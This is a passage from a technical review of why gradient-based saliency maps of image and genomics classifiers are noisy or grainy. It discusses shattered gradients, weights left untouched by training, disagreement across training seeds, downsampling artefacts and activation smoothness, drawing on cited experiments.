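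Other evidence indicates that preventing shattering isn't enough to make a network easy to train. De and Smith point out that deep linear networks with Gaussian weights are difficult to train, although their gradients are identical at every input. Balduzzi and colleagues compared two ways of making a network start out linear. In preliminary tests, an activation function with an adjustable slope for negative values worked less well than paired ReLUs, and they could not say why. Since neither network's gradients are shattered at the start, the difference must have some other cause.

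### Is shattering what makes deep plain networks hard to train?

Gradient correlation at initialization is a poor predictor of how well networks of moderate depth train. When Rao and Sohl-Dickstein compared normalization methods, batch normalization gave the least correlated gradients and the highest accuracy in a 26-layer network on CIFAR-10. Layer normalization, which rescales each example separately, gave highly correlated gradients and slower progress early in training. Low correlation may do harm only at greater depth.

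Measurements by Sankararaman and colleagues fit the theorems better. They trained convolutional networks of 16 to 100 layers on CIFAR-10, then compared the weight gradients of 100 pairs of batches. Skip connections and batch normalization each helped when used alone, but deeper networks still trained worse and their gradients conflicted more. With both together, there was relatively little conflict even at 100 layers, which matches the contrast between Theorems 2 and 3. However, the change with depth was in the most negative similarity between gradients. In wider networks, the similarities clustered more tightly around zero and training was faster, so uncorrelated gradients do not appear to be the problem by themselves.

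Skip connections may instead help by keeping gradients from exploding. Yang and colleagues found that gradients explode in normalized plain networks, which limits how deep those networks can be. Rao and Sohl-Dickstein saw no significant explosion once they added skip connections. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* explains this with Pythagoras's theorem. The branch's output is roughly perpendicular to the signal on the skip, so their squared lengths add, and growth in the branch has less effect on the whole layer. The same paper argues that residual networks succeed mainly because they are mathematically simpler than plain ones.

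Everett proposes another quantity, the rank of the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs, taken at a single input. A low rank means that most small changes to the input have almost no effect on the output, while a high rank means that information about the input survives. Every branch reduces this rank, and the skip restores some of it. The effective rank in the CIFAR-10 test above is a different measure, which compares gradients across images, and a high value of it is a sign of shattering.

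In experiments on CIFAR-10, Everett found that rank at initialization predicted which networks would train. Networks that normalize the branch's input kept a rank above 20% of their width and trained at every depth tested. In networks that normalize the sum of skip and branch, rank fell to 1 or 2% of width when the networks were deep and had large initial weights, and accuracy dropped towards chance. But the path calculation predicts much the same failures. Normalizing the sum keeps the branch's strength constant relative to the skip, so each layer multiplies the gradient correlation by a constant factor below 1, and the correlation falls exponentially with depth.

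The main obstacle to deciding between the explanations is that experiments change several quantities at once. Batch normalization, β-scaling and the position of the normalization layer all change the strength of the branch relative to the skip. Changing that strength changes gradient correlation, gradient size, rank at a single input and the similarity of different inputs' signals together. The evidence therefore makes shattering a plausible contributor to the difficulty of training deep plain networks, but does not isolate it as the cause.

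Skip connections may also help in ways largely unrelated to these quantities. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) mentions the view that layers learn more easily when they can stay close to the identity, and the view that a deep residual network can be treated as a step-by-step solution of a differential equation. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) cites Orhan and Pitkow, who argue that skip connections remove singularities, such as those caused by units that duplicate one another or have no effect.

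The same paper proves that a skip connection can help even a network with one input and a single hidden layer, which is far too shallow for its gradients to shatter. Adding a linear skip connection from input to output does not change which functions are optimal for the paper's classification problem. But when the problem includes a penalty on large weights, the skip connection ensures that any point where training converges with every example correctly classified is a global optimum.

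## Does the randomness of initialization survive training?

Path counting describes networks whose weights are still random. Balduzzi and colleagues expected gradients to shatter less as training proceeds, but did not measure this. It is clearer that the random starting weights leave traces in a finished network. Training may never change some components of the first layer's weights, and networks trained from different seeds often have very different gradients for the same image.

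### Weights that training never reaches

In a network whose first layer is fully connected, each first-layer unit has a vector w of incoming weights. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss on a training example with respect to w is the input multiplied by a single number, so gradient descent can only add multiples of the training inputs to w. If no training input has a component in some direction, w keeps its starting value in that direction, however long training lasts. This value doesn't affect the output for inputs that also have no component in that direction. But it does appear in the input gradient, which is a weighted sum of the first layer's weight vectors.

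A one-unit network with two inputs shows that the randomness of initialization can survive training. Suppose the network is f(x) = relu(w·x) and its two input values are always equal. To output 2a for every input (a, a) with a > 0, it needs w₁ + w₂ = 2. Every update is a multiple of (1, 1), so training changes the sum of the weights but leaves their difference at its random initial value.

| | Starting weights | Trained weights | Output at (a, a) | Input gradient |
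|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, 0) | 2a | (2, 0) |
| Second seed | (−0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) | 2a | (0, 2) |

The two trained networks agree on every data point, but one network's gradient is nonzero only for the first input value and the other's only for the second. Each gradient is the sum of (1, 1), which the data determine, and a part that depends on the seed, which is (1, −1) for one seed and (−1, 1) for the other.

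Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated the size of the leftover part in a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m ReLU units. The data lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ directions unused. Gradient descent trains the first layer, whose starting weights have variance 1/d, and the output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m. At an input for which k units are on, the part of the gradient in the unused directions very probably has a length between

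√(kℓ / 2md) and √(2kℓ / md).

If half the units are on and 90% of the directions are unused, this is between about 0.47 and 0.95. The task itself needs a much smaller gradient. Melamed and Caruana (2023) point out in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* that inputs with d values typically lie about √d apart, so the output can change from one class to another with an average slope of around 1/√d. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, that is about 0.04.

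The leftover weights also make it easier for a small change in the input to alter the network's prediction. Melamed and colleagues prove that moving far enough along a single unused direction, forwards or backwards, flips the predicted class of any data point, and that the distance needed is small unless the point's score is large. However, their proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows no more than three hidden units when there are 784 inputs. They describe this condition as a technical limitation, and their experiments support a broader claim. For seven data points on the line x₁ = x₂, the boundary between the classes passed close to the data in a network with 100 hidden units and in one with five layers.

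Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, can remove the leftover part. In unused directions the data never push the weights back up, so after T steps with step size η and decay strength λ, the leftover part is

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ

times its original size. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 61% of it remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 100,000. Smaller starting weights have the same effect. Melamed and colleagues reduced the first layer's starting weights in a three-layer network trained on simplified digit images. Misleading the network through the unused directions then took larger changes, while changes within the data subspace were about as effective as before.

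The Adam optimizer rescales each weight's update separately, so its updates need not be combinations of training inputs. Adam can therefore change the leftover part, but the data still do not determine what that part becomes.

### From DNA to photographs

Networks that take DNA sequences as input provide a real example of an unused direction. They usually receive four numbers for each position, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter that is present and a 0 for each of the others. The four numbers always add up to 1, so no data can determine how the output should change if all four rise together. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, argue that the gradient in this direction is random noise. They remove it by subtracting the average of the four derivatives at each position. For example, (5, 3, 3, 1) becomes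 (2, 0, 0, −2). The subtraction doesn't change the estimated effect of replacing one letter with another, because that depends only on the difference between two derivatives.

Unlike in the two-input example, training does change the weights in this direction, because the four numbers add up to 1 and not 0. But in this direction the weights only duplicate the bias, since adding a constant to all four weights for a position and subtracting it from the bias leaves the unit's value unchanged for every real sequence.

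Majdandzic and his co-authors trained several convolutional networks from 50 different initializations each, on artificial sequences planted with known patterns. Their correction consistently brought the saliency maps closer to the planted patterns. Before correction, the gradient pointed more than 30° away from the space of possible inputs at 20 to 40% of positions, and more than 60° away at 5 to 15%. Larger starting weights made the problem worse, which is good evidence that the noise comes from initialization. But most angles were close to zero, and the researchers warn that the correction does not remove other kinds of noise.

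No such exact rule holds for photographs. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 images hold 90% of the variance, and 216 hold 95%. The images still vary slightly in the other directions, so training can change the weights there, though it may do so very slowly. In linear regression, each step of gradient descent multiplies the initial error in a direction of variance v by (1 − ηv). If ηv is 0.1 for coarse structure and 0.00001 for fine detail, then 1,000 steps remove almost all of the initial error in the coarse structure but only about 1% of the error in the fine detail.

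Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so fine detail has little variance, and initial weights that survive training could contribute to the grain of saliency maps. None of these studies tests this inference, which is weakest for convolutional networks. A 3×3 filter for colour images has only 27 weights and is applied to patches from every part of every image, so training probably changes its weights in every direction to some extent. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks, and data that lie on a curved surface, to future work.

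The leftover parts of two networks' gradients should be unrelated, so comparing networks can help detect them. Melamed and Caruana prove that in two-layer networks trained from different seeds, the cosine similarity between the leftover parts is at most on the order of 1/√ℓ. They used this result to explain a film review classifier that represents each review by 32,000 numbers. Nearly all the variation lies in 6,000 directions, partly because short reviews contain padding. They trained several extra networks, excluded words with unusually large gradients, and chose the remaining words whose gradients agreed best across networks. For one negative review, the words with the largest gradients were neutral, while the chosen ones included "poor story" and "impossible plot". This is only an illustration, because the classifier doesn't necessarily rely on the words that make sense to a reader.

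### How much trained networks disagree

Woerl and colleagues measured variation across training runs in standard image classifiers. For each setting they trained 30 networks, which differed in their starting weights and in the order of the training batches. They computed a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the size of the mean gradient by the size of the gradient's standard deviation across the networks. The 30 ResNet18 networks trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, were almost equally accurate, at 87.4 to 89.1%.

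| Method and dataset | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, CIFAR-10 | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 |
| Input gradient, Imagenette | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients, Imagenette | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad, Imagenette | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| Grad-CAM, Imagenette | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

A ratio r corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about r²/(1 + r²) between the gradients of two networks. On Imagenette, this similarity is roughly 0.25 for ResNet18 and 0.15 for ResNet101. Unrelated vectors of the same dimension would have a similarity very close to zero, so the gradients do have something in common, but most of any single gradient is specific to its training run.

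Woerl and her co-authors applied SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients, but on Imagenette this did not improve on Integrated Gradients alone. A map can therefore look cleaner without agreeing better with other networks' maps. Grad-CAM was the only method to score above 1. It produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer instead of a value for every pixel.

The networks' maps differed in more than fine detail. For a picture of a golf ball, the areas that some networks highlighted barely overlapped with those in the average map, although the researchers picked these examples by hand because they varied so much. An image's signal-to-noise ratio was unrelated to how well the networks predicted its class.

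Woerl and colleagues trained groups of 20 small convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, varying the depth from one to four convolutional layers and the width from 4 to 128 filters. The ratio fell with depth and rose roughly in proportion to the square root of width. Adding ReLU units lowered it sharply, as did max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area. On Imagenette, VGG19 scored only 0.585 even with softplus, a smooth activation, in place of ReLU.

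Depth also makes gradients shatter, but the two effects need not have the same cause. Skip connections greatly reduce shattering in untrained networks, so if shattering caused the disagreement, ResNet18 should show much less of it than VGG19, a plain network of similar depth. It did on CIFAR-10, but not on Imagenette. This is weak evidence because the networks differ in other ways.

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) compared saliency maps for the same input in networks trained from different seeds. The average correlation was 0.28 on a small credit-risk dataset, where two networks agreed on little more than one of the five most important features. On images of colorectal tissue it was 0.92. So variation across runs is not always large, and a result from one dataset may not hold for another.

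Depth does not always have much effect on how consistent attributions are between networks. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* reports about the same consistency among groups of five networks with two, three or four hidden layers. Attributions from saliency methods varied three to four times as much between networks as those from Integrated Gradients. Statistics computed from many maps can be steadier than single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares models by correlating their attribution scores, and most of these correlations were highly stable across seeds.

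### Starting weights or training order?

Woerl and colleagues use "initialization noise" for all the variation between runs, including variation from batch order. To separate the effect of the starting weights from that of batch order, they trained another group of ResNet18 networks from the same starting weights. The signal-to-noise ratio was 0.830, compared with 0.694 when the starting weights varied. These networks still differed in which parts of an image they highlighted.

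These two figures permit a rough estimate of how much each cause contributes. Let the signal common to all runs have a squared length of 1, and let a and b be the variances due to the starting weights and to randomness during training. When every network starts from the same weights, their contribution to the gradient becomes part of the mean and counts as signal. Therefore

1/(a + b) = 0.694² and (1 + a)/b = 0.830²,

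which gives a ≈ 0.25 and b ≈ 1.8. By this estimate, the starting weights account for only about an eighth of the variance, and batch order and other randomness during training for the rest. The estimate relies on averages for one architecture and assumes that the shared starting weights were typical. It does not rule out an important role for weights that training never reaches, because later layers can combine the same leftover weights differently in each run.

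Black and colleagues also compared networks trained from the same seed on datasets that differed by one example. On the credit-risk data, the correlation between their saliency maps was 0.60, compared with 0.28 for networks trained from different seeds. Leaving out one example changed the gradients considerably, but changing the seed changed them more.

The type of normalization made almost no difference in Woerl and colleagues' tests. ResNet18 scored 0.694 with batch normalization and 0.702 with instance normalization, which normalizes each image separately. They did not test a network without normalization, so normalization itself may still matter.

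Small differences in this ratio between experiments mean little. The ratio for ResNet18 on Imagenette was 0.589 in the main comparison, and 0.79 when the researchers replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent and a slower training schedule. This change raised the ratio more than fixing the starting weights did, but the noise was still larger than the signal. The networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent were also slightly less accurate.

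### Averaging over networks

Averaging the gradients of n independently trained networks reduces the noise by a factor of √n. With 30 networks, the signal-to-noise ratio rises about 5.5-fold, which would raise ResNet101 on Imagenette from 0.444 to about 2.4. Reaching a ratio of 3 would require training about 26 ResNet18 networks or 46 ResNet101 networks, and this training is the method's main drawback.

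Because differentiation is linear, the average of several networks' gradients is the exact gradient of their average score. An averaged map therefore describes the ensemble that averages the networks' scores, and need not describe any single network. In the two-input example, the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which is the part that the data determine, but neither network has that gradient.

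Black and colleagues found that ensembles roughly doubled the agreement between saliency maps on their main measures. But averaging can remove only what differs between runs, so any pattern that all the networks share because of their architecture or training method stays in the average.

### Why both maps can be right

Two networks' saliency maps can disagree even when each map is right about its own network. Black and colleagues prove that even networks with identical predictions can have completely different gradients. A classifier that decides between two classes by the sign of its score can be replaced by one built from any unrelated function g that is continuous, piecewise differentiable and bounded. Adding a constant to g wherever the classifier predicts the first class makes it positive there, and subtracting a constant wherever the classifier predicts the second makes it negative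 there. The new function predicts the same classes but has the gradient of g, because adding a constant doesn't change a derivative. Its gradient differs from that of g only in a narrow strip along the boundary between the classes, where the function has to cross zero.

The theorem shows what is possible, not what training usually produces. Still, it explains why equal accuracy is no reason to expect equal gradients.

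Whether the disagreement counts as noise therefore depends on what the map is for. Woerl and her co-authors are concerned with researchers who train a classifier in order to learn about the world, for instance to find out which features of a tissue sample predict how a disease will develop. For these researchers, anything that changes with the seed is noise, and a map from one network is unreliable. Someone who wants to know how one particular network responds to its input needs that network's own gradient, including the parts that other networks do not share.

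### Do gradients stay shattered?

There is good reason to expect training to reduce shattering. In the path-counting argument, all weights are independent, so products of weights along different paths cancel on average. Training adjusts the weights together, so these products can become correlated. Gradients at two inputs could then be similar even if the inputs share few active paths.

A direct test would measure the autocorrelation of the input gradient along a line of inputs, in networks of different depths, before and after training. No published study appears to have done this. Smilkov and colleagues showed that the gradient can fluctuate erratically along a path of inputs in a trained classifier, but they did not plot the same path before training. In Hanin and Rolnick's digit classifiers, the number of region borders along a line changed little during training, but that count doesn't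 measure how much the gradient changes at each border.

The closest substitute is a baseline that Black and colleagues used, the similarity between saliency maps for different inputs to the same trained network. For 24 randomly chosen inputs, the average correlation ranged from 0.00 on the tissue images to 0.61 on pictures of clothing. It was 0.90 in a second set of networks trained on the clothing pictures, so the measurement is not very precise. The zero correlation on tissue images is compatible with shattering, but it would also arise if the network correctly relied on different features in different images. These figures cannot distinguish the two explanations because they don't cover nearly identical inputs or compare networks of different depths.

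Sankararaman and colleagues compared weight gradients in trained networks of different depths. After 200 passes through the data, gradients from different batches still conflicted more in the deeper networks. Part of their theory also applies beyond initialization. If the weight matrices do not lengthen any vector, their guarantee of low conflict between gradients weakens with depth, whether or not the weights are random.

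Gradient confusion does not measure shattering. In these experiments, the similarities between batches spread further from zero as depth increased, whereas shattering would bring them closer to zero. Sankararaman and colleagues also trained fully connected networks with no activation function, up to 1,000 layers deep, on handwritten digits. Confusion increased with depth in these networks too, even though they are linear and their input gradients therefore cannot shatter.

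## Which parts of a trained convolutional network make its saliency map grainy?

Much of the grain in a convolutional network's saliency map comes from the downsampling layers, which shrink the image, and is present before training starts. A typical classifier reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image in steps to a grid of 14 by 14 or 7 by 7 positions. Each step treats some positions differently from their neighbours, and the difference shows up in the gradient. In trained networks, the grain also depends strongly on the activation function and batch normalization, but hardly at all on depth.

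### Convolutions that skip positions

A convolutional layer with a stride of 1 applies its filter at every position. With a stride of 2, it applies the filter only at every second position in each direction, so the output has half the width and height of the input. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, demonstrate how this affects the gradient. They applied a 2×2 filter, with weights 1 and 1 in its top row and 1 and −1 in its bottom row, to a 16×16-pixel image with a stride of 2, then differentiated the sum of the outputs.

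With this filter and stride, the windows do not overlap. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one of the four weights, which is its derivative, so the gradient is the filter repeated over the whole image. Rows of 1, 1, 1, 1, … alternate with rows of 1, −1, 1, −1, …, starting with a row of 1s. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights once, and its derivative would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

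The layer in this example is linear, so its gradient varies from pixel to pixel but is the same for every image. The checkerboard would disappear in a map of absolute values, because every entry has size 1, but most filters would still leave a visible pattern. For example, a 3×3 filter of ones with a stride of 2 gives a repeating grid of derivatives of 1, 2 and 4, because each pixel lies in one, two or four windows.

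A 1×1 filter with a stride of 2 is the extreme case. It reads only one position in four, so it passes no gradient to the others. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, point out that ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such layers. They are on the skip connections where the grid shrinks, because a skip cannot copy its input unchanged into a smaller output. The branch beside each of these skips can still pass gradient to the other positions, but one position in four receives extra gradient through the skip. A gradient that went through three such skips and no branches would reach only one position in 64.

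The 2023 paper shows the effect by reconstructing images from a network's hidden activations. The method starts from noise and adjusts the image by gradient descent until it produces the same activations as the original. The paper contrasts the noisy result from an ordinary untrained ResNet34 with the result from an untrained version that shrinks the grid by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of neighbouring positions.

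They then used gradient descent to reconstruct photographs of wild animals from an early layer of a trained ResNet50, and used a second network to measure how well the results matched the originals. When the second network was another ResNet, the cosine similarity was 0.97. When it was VGG19, which shrinks its grid by max pooling, it was only 0.72. Another method, which used an image generator, scored 0.95 with the ResNet and 0.80 with VGG19. This suggests that gradient descent leaves noise in places where it has little effect on ResNets but more on VGG19.

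### Max pooling

Max pooling divides the grid into small windows, usually 2×2, and passes on only the largest value in each. In a 2×2 window, the derivative is 1 for that value and 0 for the other three. Average pooling passes on the mean, so all four derivatives are 1/4. Suppose a window contains 3, 7, 5 and 1, and the gradient arriving from the layers above is 4. Max pooling sends back 0, 4, 0 and 0, while average pooling sends back 1, 1, 1 and 1.

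Unlike a strided convolution, max pooling selects a position that depends on the image. If the 5 in this window rose to 7.1, the whole gradient would move to that position. Max pooling can therefore make the gradient vary more between inputs, as well as making it grainier across pixels.

Muzellec and colleagues traced the gradient backwards through ResNet50 and computed the slope of its spatial power spectrum at every layer to find where fine detail enters. Near the output, the gradient had no strong fine pattern. At each max-pooling step between blocks of layers, the slope jumped towards zero, which indicates more high frequencies, and a checkerboard pattern appeared in the gradient. The layers within each block barely changed the slope.

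The jumps alone are weak evidence because the grid size changes at the same points, and Muzellec and her co-authors warn against comparing slopes between blocks for this reason. Comparing different networks at the same layer avoids the problem. An untrained ResNet50 had nearly the same slopes as the trained one, so this grain does not come from training. A version with average pooling in place of both max pooling and strided convolutions had clearly fewer high frequencies, which shows the effect of downsampling in general and not of max pooling alone.

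VGG16 provides a cleaner test because max pooling is its only form of downsampling. Its gradient also gained high frequencies at each max-pooling layer, both before and after training. Average pooling had the opposite effect, leaving the gradient smoother than the convolutions did. In the trained network, the convolutions between pooling layers gradually smoothed the gradient. Muzellec and colleagues also varied the pooling stride. A stride of 1, which keeps the grid at full size, added less fine detail than a stride of 2, while a stride of 4 added about as much as a stride of 2. The grain therefore comes partly from selecting a maximum and partly from skipping positions.

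*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) uses a modified ResNet18. The standard network starts with a 7×7 convolution with a stride of 2, followed by max pooling. The paper removes the max pooling because it made the saliency maps too noisy to use. It also replaces the first convolution with a 3×3 one with a stride of 1, because the larger filter gave less specific maps.

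*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) nevertheless recommends max pooling. The paper compares VGG-16 with a version of ResNet-50 that has one max-pooling layer near the input and otherwise downsamples with strided convolutions. Grabska-Barwińska made a saliency map from each layer and removed pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranked lowest, until the predicted class changed. As a control, Grabska-Barwińska repeated the test with maps made for other images. These maps contain no information about the image being tested, so if removing very few pixels changes the class, the map's texture is probably the cause.

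In ResNet-50, the control maps were most disruptive when they came from layers just before a strided reduction. No layers in VGG-16 stood out in this way. Grabska-Barwińska suspects that downsampling without pooling creates high-frequency artefacts.

The two conclusions about max pooling are compatible because they compare it with different alternatives. Max pooling appears to be worse than average pooling but better than a strided convolution on its own. The comparison with strided convolution is less certain, since the test measured disruption rather than the spectrum, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 differ in much besides their downsampling.

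### Replacing the downsampling layers

If downsampling causes grain, a network with gentler downsampling should have smoother gradients even if its predictions stay the same. Herdt and colleagues tested this in *Smooth Deep Saliency*. In trained ResNets, they replaced every strided convolution except the first with a 3×3 convolution, a bilinear reduction and another 3×3 convolution. They trained each replacement to reproduce the original layer's output and kept the rest of the network fixed.

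Grain was measured by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values. Each map was first rescaled so that its overall magnitude did not affect the result.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in total variation of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.29% | 73.12% | 11.1% |
| ResNet50 | 76.15% | 76.05% | 8.2% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 57.89% | 57.86% | 14.1% |

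In a ResNet18 that detects tumours in tissue images, the total variation fell by 16.9%. So networks with almost the same accuracy can differ in how grainy their gradients are, which is good evidence that some of the grain comes from the downsampling method.

The reductions are modest, however. Any map that outlines an object has some total variation, so the share of unwanted grain removed is probably larger than these percentages, but the experiment cannot measure how much larger. Herdt and his co-authors also computed their maps at hidden layers and left the first downsampling step unchanged, so their figures exclude any grain that this step adds on the way to the pixels.

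Another method needs no training. At each strided layer after the first, it averages the gradient with three copies of itself, shifted by one position across, down, and both. In the 2×2 example, this replaces the values 1, 1, 1 and −1 with their average, 0.5, at every pixel, so the checkerboard disappears. Total variation fell by between 13.2% and 27.2%, but the resulting map is no longer the network's own gradient. The drop is also weaker evidence about the cause, because local averaging smooths a map whatever causes its grain.

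### Grid textures in ResNets

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, compared saliency maps from ResNet-50 and VGG-16, using the input gradient and two modified versions of it. The ResNet-50 maps had additional grid-like textures, both with random weights and after training. They conjectured that skip connections cause these textures and left the analysis to future work. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) also reports a grid pattern in ResNet explanations, fainter outside the object, and mentions the same conjecture. Neither paper tests skip connections separately from the rest of the architecture.

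The texture may come mainly from the few skip connections that use strided 1×1 layers, rather than from skip connections in general. Most skips in a ResNet copy the gradient to every position, so they cannot create a grid pattern. The strided ones, which shrink the feature map, pass the gradient to only one position in four, which would create one. If so, changing how these few skips shrink the feature map should remove most of the texture, even with the ordinary skips left in place. Muzellec and colleagues came close to testing this with a ResNet50 that used average pooling. Only the downsampling had changed, and the checkerboard was much weaker.

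### When is an untrained map white noise?

Path counting showed that the saliency map of an untrained fully connected network is white noise at any depth. For a convolutional network, whether the map is white noise depends on how the network turns its last grid of values into a class score.

Nie and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer of random filters, ReLU units and a fully connected output layer. They proved that, with enough filters, the saliency map is close to independent Gaussian noise at every pixel. Neighbouring pixels share filter weights, but every position has its own random output weight, and the random signs of these weights cancel the correlation. More exactly, the covariance matrix of the map is

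I − Λ / 2p,

where I is the identity matrix, which on its own would mean pure white noise, p is the number of weights in a filter, and Λ depends on the patches of the image. For an image of normal size, the second term is negligible. Nie and his co-authors extended the argument to deeper networks. In their experiments, the map of a random network still looked like noise when they added max pooling or used an untrained VGG-16. Downsampling can hardly add visible grain to a map that is already white noise.

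ResNets instead average the last grid over all positions, so every position has the same output weights. Each path that starts at one pixel therefore has a counterpart that starts at the next pixel and uses the same weights, shifted by one position. The covariance between the derivatives at the two pixels then depends on how many of these pairs have both paths active. This is the earlier path count for two inputs, with two neighbouring patches of one image in place of two images. The single-filter network that Adebayo and colleagues analysed is the simplest example, since it sums over all positions.

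A stride of 2 breaks this match. Paths from neighbouring pixels now pass through different filter weights, so the pixels' derivatives become uncorrelated, but the weights match again for pixels two apart, and the correlation returns. This produces a pattern that repeats every two pixels. The papers don't extend path counting to neighbouring pixels in this way, but the result agrees with what Muzellec and colleagues saw in an untrained ResNet50, where the checkerboard emerged at the first downsampling step reached in the backward pass.

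### Expected frequency and sharp changes in the function

Downsampling patterns exist regardless of what a network has learned. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) instead look for a cause in the learned function. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, they argue that a map is grainy when the class score changes sharply as pixel values change.

To measure grain, they define the expected frequency of a map,

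EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

where ω is spatial frequency and S(ω) is the map's power spectrum, averaged over all directions and rescaled so that it adds up to 1. Expected frequency is thus the average frequency in the map, weighted by power. If 80% of the power is at 10 cycles per image and 20% is at 100, the expected frequency is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. If the second share rises to 30%, the expected frequency rises to 37.

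Their main theorem relates the spatial frequency of a map, which is how quickly it changes from one pixel to the next, to the frequency of a function, which is how quickly its output changes as a pixel becomes brighter or darker. According to the theorem, the high-frequency tails of the two spectra are proportional for images whose neighbouring pixels are similar.

The proof treats the trained network as a kernel method, an approximation that becomes accurate for very wide layers under certain conditions. The network's output is then a weighted sum of similarities to the training images,

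f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

where k, the neural tangent kernel, measures how similar two inputs are from the network's point of view. For ReLU networks, this kernel resembles the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x′|), which has a sharp peak where the two inputs are equal. Its slope jumps from positive to negative at that point. A Gaussian kernel has a rounded peak and no jump.

Mehrpanah and his co-authors then simplify to a single training image and follow a row of pixels. Let Δ(τ) be the difference in brightness between the training image and the image under study at position τ. Suppose that Δ changes sign at a position τ*. Since neighbouring pixels are similar, Δ(τ) is close to α(τ − τ*) around that point, for some constant α. As the row passes τ*, the slope of a sharply peaked kernel jumps, and the saliency map has an abrupt edge there. The power spectrum of the map is then

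ω² |k̂(ω)|² / α²,

where k̂ is the Fourier transform of the kernel. A kernel with a sharper peak has a heavier tail, and so does the map. Additional sign changes make the tail larger without changing how fast it falls.

The proof's weak point is that it applies the kernel to one pixel at a time, whereas the ordinary Laplace kernel depends on the Euclidean distance between whole images. The ordinary kernel's derivative with respect to the pixel at τ is proportional to Δ(τ), which passes smoothly through zero and gives no abrupt edge. The jump does occur if the distance between images is the sum of the absolute differences at each pixel. Mehrpanah and colleagues also assume, without proof, that the features a network learns vary as smoothly across pixels as the images do, and they acknowledge that this excludes sharp edges in the images. The theorem is therefore more useful as a motivation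 for their experiments than as an explanation of grain in real networks.

### Smoothing the ReLU

The experiments used convolutional networks with three to five layers and no skip connections or batch normalization. Most of the networks used softplus instead of ReLU, which softplus approaches as its parameter β grows. Dombrowski and colleagues had trained their network with ReLU and switched to softplus only to compute explanations. Here the softplus networks were trained with softplus from the start, so each of their maps is the exact gradient of the network that makes the predictions.

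Averaged over ten seeds, expected frequency rose with β on pictures of clothing, on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette at two resolutions. For the Imagenette network, it was 0.390 × 10⁻⁴ with ReLU and 0.202 × 10⁻⁴ with softplus at β = 0.9, a 48% reduction without smoothing the map itself. Because the networks were otherwise identical, this is the clearest evidence that the activation function affects grain in trained networks.

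It is less clear how far the result applies to networks in normal use, because Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training once validation accuracy reached 60% on Imagenette, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on the clothing pictures. The ResNet18 networks that Woerl and colleagues trained on Imagenette reached 87 to 89%. Mehrpanah and colleagues capped accuracy because ReLU networks usually train faster than softplus ones, and comparing networks of unequal accuracy would have made it hard to separate the effect of smoothness from that of training progress.

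When Mehrpanah and his co-authors removed the cap and trained for about 200 passes through the Imagenette images, networks with larger β still had heavier tails, but the trend was less clear. The smoothest networks were also less accurate, so part of the reduction in grain may have occurred because they failed to learn fine detail that helps classification. A later section examines this possibility.

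The spectra also had peaks at middle frequencies, which Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute to the networks' reliance on edges. The peaks became less pronounced as the researchers reduced the images from 224 to 46 pixels across. Downsampling could produce similar peaks, since a grid that repeats every four pixels adds power at a quarter of a cycle per pixel. These experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

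### Batch normalization, skip connections and depth

Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained networks on Imagenette with and without batch normalization and skip connections, using slightly deeper networks to make room for the skips. Batch normalization generally made the high-frequency tail much heavier, while skip connections made it slightly heavier. ReLU gave a heavier tail than softplus with or without either component.

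Normalization folds into the weights after training, so the extra grain must be something the network learned. Mehrpanah et al. note that this agrees with earlier work in which normalization helped networks learn high-frequency information.

In a separate experiment, changing the number of layers hardly affected the spectrum, as kernel theory had predicted. Changing the learning rate altered the shape of the curves but not the overall behaviour of the tail. Adding Gaussian noise to the images during training made a negligible difference.

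These results are limited by how the spectra were computed, as well as by the small networks and the accuracy caps. Mehrpanah and colleagues first replaced each value in the map with its rank, so the entries 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 10 would become four evenly spaced values. Ranking prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the spectrum, but it also makes faint background noise count as much as the brightest part of the object. Expected frequency can therefore differ from what a viewer notices. They acknowledge that the procedure is very sensitive to small variations in the gradient, and they averaged the spectra of 1,000 images to reduce the problem.

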